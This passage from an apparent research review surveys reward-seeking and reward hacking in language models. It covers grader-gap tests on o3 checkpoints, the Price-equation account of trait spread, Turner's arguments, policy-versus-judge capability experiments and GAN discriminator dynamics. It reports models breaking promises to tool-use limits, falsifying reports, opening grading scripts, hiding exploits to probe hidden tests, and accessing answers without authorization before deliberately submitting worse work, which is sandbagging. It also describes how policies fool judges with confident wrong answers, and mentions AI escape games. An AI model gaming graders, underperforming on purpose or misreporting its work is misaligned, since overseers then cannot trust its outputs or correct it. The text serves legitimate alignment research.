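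The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead describes fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In some, automated graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents describe what graders and users prefer but never how AI models respond, so the models can't copy a described behaviour.

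The opposing preference matters. In early experiments, a model that learned only about one party's taste often assumed that the others shared it. It might then write comprehensions to please users. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of each model on documents with the preferences reversed, and compared the two:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them)

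If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap. Most comparisons convert the rates to log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), because a habit that is already nearly universal has little room to grow in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, going from 90 to 99 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 92.

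The researchers checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the favoured party correctly every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. This may be due more to that version's training than to a flaw in the method, because the unmodified model already favoured the grader and training to please users had been the least successful.

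### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive stages of one o3 training run. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints may differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

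The grader's lead over each of its three rivals, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, every gap should have widened, so that explanation is less likely. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including realistic programming exercises.

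A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
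|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at nearly the 87 percent rate before it learned anything from the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it held this belief, but much less honest under the other belief. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

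The researchers also applied the coding-style measure to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to reward hack. The average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which had learned hacking less thoroughly. So training on exploits can strengthen the wider habit of pleasing the grader.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and the only attempt to repeat it on another model found no such effect. That attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. The invented documents also described an automated code grader, so neither experiment shows how a policy trained mainly on a reward model would behave.

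### Why varied training might favour it

Training can spread a trait that nobody intended to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, let z be 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The average of w is 1. Then

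change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

Here p is the trait's current frequency, and w₁ and w₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it. Suppose 10 percent of answers mention the grader, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.18 on average and the probability of the others by 0.98. The trait's frequency rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, to 11.8 percent. Mentioning the grader can become more frequent without causing higher scores, as long as it is more common in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO.

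Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a related aim. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues present *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training setups.

Varied training could be one such pressure, because every environment reinforces a habit that helps in all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each training step multiplies the odds of a useful habit by 1.1. A local habit helps in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards helps equally in all of them but starts out 1,000 times rarer. After 100 steps in a single environment, both habits have grown by the same factor, so the general one is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 100 steps are spread evenly over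 ten environments, each local habit gets only 10 steps and its odds grow 2.6-fold, while the odds of the general habit grow nearly 14,000-fold. The general habit is then about five times as common as any local one.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. With enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

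The invented example assumes that thinking about the grader carries over fully from one environment to the next and earns the same reward in each. Careful arithmetic and checking one's work also help in almost every environment, so varied training should strengthen honest general skills too. The o3 experiment does not show which effect is larger, because it followed one run over time and did not compare more varied training with less varied training.

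### Turner's case against reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that the training algorithm uses reward to decide how to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Nothing in that process requires the network to want reward or even to represent it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, passes on Turner's example of a robot that is rewarded for collecting trash. The robot may simply learn to grab trash when it sees it in the middle of its view.

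On this account, a goal of getting reward would have to develop like any other. The network would need to have thoughts about reward, and those thoughts would need to lead to rewarded actions more reliably than simpler patterns do. The trash-grabbing pattern may already earn all the available reward, in which case thoughts about reward would add little. Real networks don't learn the policy with the highest possible reward, which would exploit every error in its grader. An agent that cares about something else might even avoid a source of reward that would change it, as a person might refuse an addictive drug.

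Turner also argued, in *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022), against building agents that aim to get a grader's approval for their plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and making the grader more robust only starts a contest with the agent's intelligence. An agent can instead care about the outcome directly. A student who wants to understand history, rather than just get a high mark, has no use for an essay that tricks the examiner. Turner concludes that the contest comes from a design choice, so developers don't have to accept it as a permanent part of alignment.

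Much of the evidence on reward hacking fits Turner's description. A policy can learn to answer "Thought process:" because the judge accepted it, without having any concept of a judge, and the same may be true of the policy that invented a rule against its user's request. The Price equation doesn't assume goals either. Højmark and colleagues themselves cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. Olmo 3 showed no sign of reward-seeking, which it probably would have if reinforcement learning always produced reward-seekers.

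The late o3 checkpoint is harder to reconcile with the expectation that thoughts about reward will seldom matter. Unlike a trash-collecting robot, a language model already has a concept of a grader when reinforcement learning begins. If thinking about the grader leads to a better-scoring answer, training strengthens that way of thinking by the mechanism Turner describes. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

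None of this shows that a model values reward for its own sake. A model that pleased graders to protect some other goal would show the same grader gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. Which one develops may also depend on the model's state before reinforcement learning. In a toy model from the research group Geodesic, habits that are already common tend to gain the most.

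Developers can follow Turner's design advice and not make approval an agent's explicit aim, but they still train the agent on a grader's scores. Nobody built o3 to look for its grader, yet some checkpoints from this run often searched for the grading script and opened it. The grader-gap experiments, however, don't address part of Turner's argument. They measured whether a model follows the grader's *known preferences*, which it can do without searching for the grader's mistakes.

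### Reasoning toward an exploit

A policy that searches for the grader's mistakes could find an exploit without first sampling it by chance. In the earlier example, the exploit took five unusual choices, and the policy completed it only once in 100,000 answers. If the policy instead used its knowledge of graders to form a plan, and then made each choice 90 percent of the time, it would complete the exploit in 59 percent of answers. An exposure estimate from before training would badly understate the risk, because the policy would become much more likely to make those choices as soon as it formed the plan.

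Patching the judge would also achieve less against a policy that has learned to work out what the judge can't check. If the judge started rejecting one empty phrase, such a policy could work out another exploit immediately, while a policy that had only learned to write that phrase would have to find a replacement by sampling. The same reasoning could also work on a judge the policy had never encountered. Schoen, one of the researchers on the o3 experiments, observes that models search for a literal grader and also reason more generally about which graders are likely in a given kind of environment.

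Some models show early signs of deliberate probing. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. They also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Both evaluations had files or answers to find, unlike a reward model that returns only a number.

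General knowledge about graders would help a policy more with a reward model's widely known weaknesses, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, than with its peculiar ones. If a particular reward model gives high scores to answers that repeat the prompt, a policy wouldn't know this from what it has read about graders. It would have to try such an answer and see the score.

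## Must a policy be more capable than its evaluator to exploit it?

A policy that can work out what its grader checks can skip much of the trial and error that other policies need. This suggests that exploitation depends on how the policy's capability compares with the evaluator's. Kenton and colleagues take this view, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". According to this *gap account*, the difference in capability determines how soon a policy begins to exploit its evaluator and how far it goes. The alternative is the *evaluator-quality account*, in which both depend mainly on the evaluator's weaknesses and much less on the policy's capability.

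The two accounts lead to different advice. If the gap matters most, a judge that works for one policy may fail for the next, stronger one, so developers have to keep improving it. If the evaluator's quality matters most, a good judge stays useful as policies improve, but a poor one is unsafe even with a much weaker policy.

### Why a weaker policy can succeed

A policy can exploit an evaluator through a single error within its reach, so the evaluator has to be right about everything the policy might write. Suppose a policy can write 200 kinds of bad answer, and an evaluator has a 99 percent chance of handling each kind correctly. If those chances are independent, the chance that it handles all 200 correctly is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The other 87 percent of the time, it mishandles at least one kind, and exploiting that error may take no more skill than writing that kind of answer.

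Several of the earlier results show that a policy doesn't have to be more capable overall than its evaluator to exploit it. The Go adversaries lost to a novice, an 8-billion-parameter attacker defeated a 340-billion-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter policy invented rules that fooled a 120-billion-parameter judge.

To exploit an evaluator's error, a policy must first produce answers that trigger it. In one control run by Lyu and colleagues, a policy without planted patterns wrote only 5 answers of the known exploitable kinds in 76,800 attempts, and it never learned to exploit them. Greater capability could still make exploitation faster or deeper by enabling the policy to trigger more errors.

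### Evidence that the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

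The overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and a 9 percent chance when the evader is rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general capability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

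The four games gave very different results:

- In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, both roles improved with general capability, and the overseers improved faster.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. Stronger evaders did much better, while stronger overseers improved only slightly.
- In Debate, two models argue before a judge. Stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at beating the judge.
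- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. Stronger monitors did better, and stronger escapees hardly did.

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They estimated that, across a 400-point gap in general capability, the chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate but only 9.4 to 13.5 percent in the other three games.

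These estimates are worrying, but the game results support the gap account less than the formula suggests. In Debate and Wargames, only the overseer's capability made much difference. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. The models also played from prompts, without training against their overseers, so the results don't show what a policy could learn from thousands of scored attempts.

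*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the gap account. In this study, 15 models checked one another's solutions without reference answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to spot, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

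But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weaker model is wrong 40 percent of the time and the stronger one 10 percent. At the rejection rates above, the checker would wrongly accept 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8 percent of all the weaker model's answers and 0.10 × 0.83 = 8.3 percent of the stronger model's. In this example, the stronger model's errors are harder to catch, but fewer of its answers are wrongly rewarded at the start of training.

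When Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning during training and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy began to exploit it sooner. This fits both accounts, because the change made the judge worse and also widened the capability gap between it and the policy.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

To distinguish between the accounts, Wang compared pairings of a policy and a judge for which the capability gap and the judge's quality predicted different outcomes. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33 and 61 percent of held-out grade-school math problems. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang trained 12 pairings using GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250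 steps, and repeated most of them two to four times.

Some judges accept more answers than others, so Wang first set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80 percent of correct answers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that score above this threshold. The *fooled fraction* measures how much of the possible increase in that rate the policy has achieved:

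fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86 percent late in training. The fooled fraction is the rise in the acceptance rate divided by the largest possible rise, so it was about 0.595 / 0.735, or 0.81. Wang recorded when this fraction first stayed at or above 0.5, and measured the depth of exploitation as its average over steps 101 to 150.

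Wang measured a judge's quality by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The gap was then

judge's lead = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) is the log-odds of p

Wang chose two comparisons before training any policy against the 3-billion-parameter judge. In each, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was also the smaller of the two judges:

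| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Judge's lead | Step at which fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Under the gap account, a judge with a larger capability lead over the policy should resist being fooled for at least as long and let through no more errors. The opposite happened in both comparisons. In the first, the weaker policy reached the 0.5 threshold for the fooled fraction 3.5 times sooner. A threshold of 0.3 is fairer, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5, and the weaker policy reached that threshold 2.6 times sooner.

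Across the 12 pairings, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so policies exploited better judges less deeply. Its correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, with an uncertainty range that included zero. But the pairings could not formally separate the two accounts for either depth or speed, because the two measures overlap too much. The lead is the same AUC on a different scale, minus a constant for each policy. The pairings also shared policies and judges, so they were not 12 independent tests.

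Wang measured each judge's AUC on the answers of the policy it would train. Four judges trained both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's AUC was 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger policy's. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that a better model's errors are harder to recognize. Yet after Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread, the larger policy did not exploit any of these four judges more deeply than the smaller one did.

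A judge's size and initial AUC didn't fully explain how exploitable it was. Within each family, the smaller policy exploited the larger judge less deeply, but judges of similar size differed across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth of exploitation was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, even though the Llama and OLMo judges had almost the same initial AUC, at 0.84 and 0.83.

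Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy. It had 0.6 billion parameters and the policy had 1.5 billion, but they solved about the same share of problems, so Wang didn't test a judge that was clearly worse than its policy at the task. Exploitation was no deeper or faster than with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. However, both judges already accepted nearly every wrong answer, which left little room for a difference, and they came from different model generations.

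Writing the wrong answers required no special ability. Wang read 220 accepted answers, 20 for each of 11 pairings. The policy had planned the solution incorrectly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54, and misread a quantity in 28. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter policy exploited judges up to 16 times its size by writing confident solutions with such mistakes.

### Larger policies and larger evaluators

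Other experiments mostly support the view that a larger policy doesn't automatically exploit its evaluator more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, about 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model they were optimized against. The difference between the reward model's scores and the gold standard's was almost the same for both policies. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also found similar exploitation rates across three policy sizes in their rubric experiments.

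In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter policy learned to summarize posts by training against a 1-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its win rate rose from 46.4 to 87.3 percent, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. A 1-billion-parameter policy in the same study finished at 28.6 percent with the same judge. If larger policies exploited their reward models more, the opposite result would be expected, but the large policy had only one run, and the two experiments used different gold standards.

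*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied both sizes more widely. Each Qwen3 policy wrote two stories per prompt, an AI judge chose one, and DPO trained the policy toward that choice. The gold standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, gave Elo ratings to stories from different stages of training.

A 4-billion-parameter policy continued to benefit from judges larger than itself, so a judge that only matched its size wasn't enough to get the best results. With judges that answered without reasoning, the policy's average rating over its five best stages was 1467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 for 8 billion and 1630 for 14 billion. These ratings don't show whether the judge's own quality or its lead over the policy made the difference, because a larger judge has more of both.

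Whether larger policies declined in quality earlier in training depended on the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, quality peaked near the end of training for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, as the gap account predicts, but the largest policy also reached the highest peak. With a judge that did not reason, larger policies simply wrote better stories by the gold standard.

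These results also complicate the evaluator-quality account. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often on human-written stories, but training against judges that answered immediately produced higher-rated policies in seven of eight comparisons. In a separate test, a judge from an earlier stage of training, with 79.2 percent accuracy, provided better rewards than a later version with 82.3 percent. As with other judges, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how good the rewards would be.

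These story ratings are limited evidence because the gold standard, like the judges that did best, answered without reasoning and may have shared their preferences. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the policy trained without a reasoning judge in only 42 of them. In one highly rated run, 94 percent of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line.

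### Solving, checking and searching

"Capability" can refer to skill at the task, skill at finding errors, or the effect of a large training budget. The gap account is hard to test partly because a model can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

An evaluator can be worse at a task than the policy and still grade the policy's work well. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge solutions to integration problems from a university contest. Finding an integral can be hard, but checking one mainly takes differentiation, which follows fixed rules. GPT-4o solved 42 percent of the problems itself, while the policy improved from 50 to 67 percent during training. The researchers saw no sign that the policy was gaming the judge, but they stopped the run to save money while it was still improving, so exploitation might have appeared later.

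The same researchers found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was a much less reliable judge. They trained the model on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge, and the policy learned to exploit the judge under three of them. Under the fourth and most explicit set, the policy improved by about 20 percent, as much as when an exact checker supplied the reward. The policy and judge started out equally capable in all four runs, so the instructions alone made the difference.

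The two judges faced different tasks, and the small Qwen judge also helped its policy improve on integration problems, so we can't simply conclude that small judges fail and GPT-4o does not. The judges saw only the final answer, not the explanation, which left the policy less room to persuade them.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers further evidence that checking can be easier than solving. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, and human experts marked each step. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

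This advantage shrinks when problems are too hard for the checker. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, but their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, even for those that were better at solving problems. GPT-4o was also little better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at filtering out a strong policy's mistakes. A better evaluator can therefore be hard to obtain when the policy is most capable.

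A policy can make up for a lack of skill at the task with training, as the Go adversaries did over up to a million games. The smallest policy in Wang's experiments needed much less training. At 64 answers per step, it brought the 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction to 0.5 after about 1,700 scored answers. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, only one of four runs reached that level, after about 7,600 answers.

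A frozen evaluator does not learn as the policy trains against it, so comparing the two models before training misses an advantage that the policy gains with every step. It is also risky to rely on a better judge merely because it takes longer to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, larger non-reasoning judges raised peak quality but only delayed the decline.

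### Exploits that do need a capable policy

A weak policy can't carry out some exploits, however poor the evaluator is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in four simulated settings with nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the policy's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some experiments they also varied how long the policy trained, how precisely it could act or how accurately it could observe. Pursuing the flawed reward lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the true reward dropped suddenly as the network grew.

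One case resembled the earlier traffic example, in which cars raise the average speed by blocking on-ramps. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, and only larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp. In a simulated epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections had visibly risen. This protected public health and the economy, but it caused political damage that the reward did not measure.

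More capability did not always do harm. In an Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so both rewards rose.

These rewards were fixed formulas, so they had no capability for a policy to surpass. At the threshold, policies became able to carry out the exploit, so a jump in exploitation as policies grow need not come from a capability gap between policy and evaluator. Wang acknowledges that experiments with two small policies can't rule out similar thresholds for AI judges.

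How much capability matters therefore depends on the exploit:

| Exploit | What the policy needs | Does more capability help? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer or stock phrase | To write it by chance often enough | Little |
| Padding, flattery or partly met rubric criteria | Habits it already has | Little, judging by the rubric experiments |
| Ordinary wrong solution that looks right | Fluent writing | It makes errors harder to spot but also rarer |
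| Consistent argument for a wrong answer that the evaluator can't check | Long, coherent reasoning | Probably |
| Plan with many coordinated steps | The skill to carry it out, or a search that rewards partial progress | Yes |
| Exploit worked out from knowledge of graders | An accurate idea of what the grader will miss | Probably |

Improving the evaluator is the better protection against the first three kinds, since even a very weak policy can use them. The gap account is more plausible for the last three, but researchers have tested it least there. Kenton and colleagues came closest, with a policy that began slightly below the judge at competition-style mathematics and soon overtook it, but both models could already solve most of the problems. None of these experiments trained a policy on work that its evaluator could barely check.

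## What do GANs and adversarial imitation learning show about fooling a learned discriminator?

A frozen evaluator falls behind the policy that trains against it. Researchers training image generators met this problem years before reward models became common in chatbot training. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one network produces fakes and another, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator's output is the first network's only training signal, so it serves as a reward model, but one that keeps learning throughout training.

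### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A *generator* G turns random numbers z into an output such as an image. The discriminator D takes an output x and estimates the probability that it is real. Both networks play for the same quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real data and the second is over fakes. The discriminator raises the total by assigning probabilities near 1 to real data and near 0 to fakes. The generator lowers the total by producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as real.

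For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where p_real and p_fake are the densities of real and fake data. If an output is three times as common among real data as among fakes, D is 75 percent. The log-odds are then log p_real(x) − log p_fake(x).

If the fakes follow exactly the same distribution as the real data, the discriminator gives every sample a one-half probability of being real, and neither network can improve. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum. Training reaches it if the networks can represent any function, the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and the generator makes small enough updates. Real networks don't meet these conditions. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues made only one discriminator update for each generator update.

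### Training against a frozen discriminator

In a simple example, the real data are normally distributed around 1 and the fakes around −1, both with variance 1. The best discriminator's log-odds are

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The discriminator gives a typical fake, at −1, a 12 percent chance of being real, and a typical real point, at 1, an 88 percent chance.

If this discriminator is frozen and the generator can shift its fakes, every move to the right raises the score. This remains true after the fakes reach the real data at 1, so the generator keeps moving them right indefinitely. At 10, the discriminator's odds that a point is real are about 485 million to 1, although real data almost never fall that far out. Those odds are still correct for the original task, because a point at 10 is far more likely to come from a distribution centred on 1 than from one centred on −1, and the discriminator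 was trained only on fakes from the latter.

Retraining it on the new fakes reverses the direction:

| Mean of the fakes | Best discriminator's log-odds | Direction that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | Right |
| 0 | x − 0.5 | Right |
| 1 | 0 everywhere | None |
| 10 | 49.5 − 9x | Left |

Retraining the discriminator once isn't enough, because one frozen at the last row would push the generator off to the left instead. GANs therefore update the discriminator continually while the generator takes small steps.

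A KL penalty can also stop the generator. The earlier formula for the best penalized policy, π₀·exp(r/β), centres the fakes in this example on −1 + 2/β. With the discriminator still frozen, the fakes match the real data exactly when β is 1, but are centred on 19 when β is 0.1. So a frozen discriminator can be enough, but only if the penalty is right and the discriminator's scores are accurate everywhere the policy goes.

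Reward models learn from a similar comparison. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs where one source's answer is always marked as better than the other's, its ideal score is again the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two sources assign to an answer, plus a constant for each prompt. Such a score measures which source an answer resembles, and it can stop tracking quality once the policy writes answers unlike either source's.

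The example with the frozen discriminator is closer to ordinary language-model training than the Go attacks are, because the generator's reward is the learned score. But a GAN's generator also receives the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change each output to raise the score. Most language-model policies don't receive this gradient and have to find improvements by sampling.

Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the frozen experiment on text, without that gradient, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an extra output layer and was trained to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's. The student was then trained with GRPO, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

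When the researchers froze a trained discriminator, the student began to hack it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps, even though the discriminator was no larger than the student. The comparison mainly shows that one obvious exploit, excessive length, disappeared. For their main results, the researchers also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length, so those results would not show a late decline.

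With adversarial training, GPT-4o's average score for the best student, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rose from 50.0 to 52.1. The same model scored 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and the teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also usually preferred the adversarially trained students.

### When both networks keep learning

Continual updating stops the generator from running off to infinity, but it doesn't guarantee that training settles down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a GAN that has only two parameters. All the real data sit at 0, all the fakes sit at a single point θ, and the discriminator's score is a straight line with slope ψ. With infinitely small updates, training keeps

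θ² + ψ² = constant

so the two parameters go round in a circle. Suppose the fakes start at 1 and the slope at 0. The discriminator learns to give lower scores to points on the right, which pushes the fakes left. By the time they reach 0, the slope is at its steepest, so they overshoot to −1. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the cycle repeats. If both networks update at the same time in steps of any fixed size, the circle even widens.

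Adding noise to the data or penalizing steep slopes in the discriminator makes this small GAN converge. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that without such a penalty, a newer loss that compares each fake with a real example also cycles instead of converging. Ye and colleagues used a loss of this type, but their runs were still stable, perhaps because they first trained both networks on the teacher's answers and limited the length of training.

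In language-model training, circling could mean that old faults return. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the latest answers is then trained on refusals and may lose its ability to recognize invented facts. The researchers kept a pool of recent comparisons and used them for half of each discriminator batch, while the student still learned only from new answers. With the pool, the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers once instead of six times. The students' scores on chat benchmarks rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, a modest gain.

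*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes *mode collapse*, in which all of a generator's outputs can converge on the single point that the discriminator currently rates most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves all its outputs to another. A discriminator that judges one output at a time can't detect that the outputs are identical, so the paper proposes letting it compare the outputs in a batch. Most reward models and AI judges also grade each answer separately, so they can't directly detect that a policy gives the same refusal to every prompt or opens nearly every story with the same line.

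A discriminator can also become too good to learn from. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and then trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100 percent accuracy, sometimes in under 50 updates. It did so even after 25 passes, when the fakes looked remarkably good. Real and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and they proved that when these parts barely overlap, a perfect discriminator exists whose score is flat around almost every image. The score then doesn't show the generator which small change would make a fake more realistic.

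In the original game, the generator's training signal also shrinks in proportion to D, the probability the discriminator gives that a fake is real. When D is 0.01 percent, the signal is one five-thousandth of what it is at 50 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that the generator maximize log D instead. That restores the signal, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the updates became unstable as the discriminator improved.

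GRPO does not need the discriminator's gradient, only differences between the scores in a group, but those can disappear too. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that a critic can accurately separate the teacher's answers from the student's while giving all the student's answers nearly the same score. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 5 and two student answers score −3.00 and −3.01. GRPO turns that difference of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, even if it is only noise, and the student learns almost nothing useful from the scores.

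### Imitating an expert's behaviour

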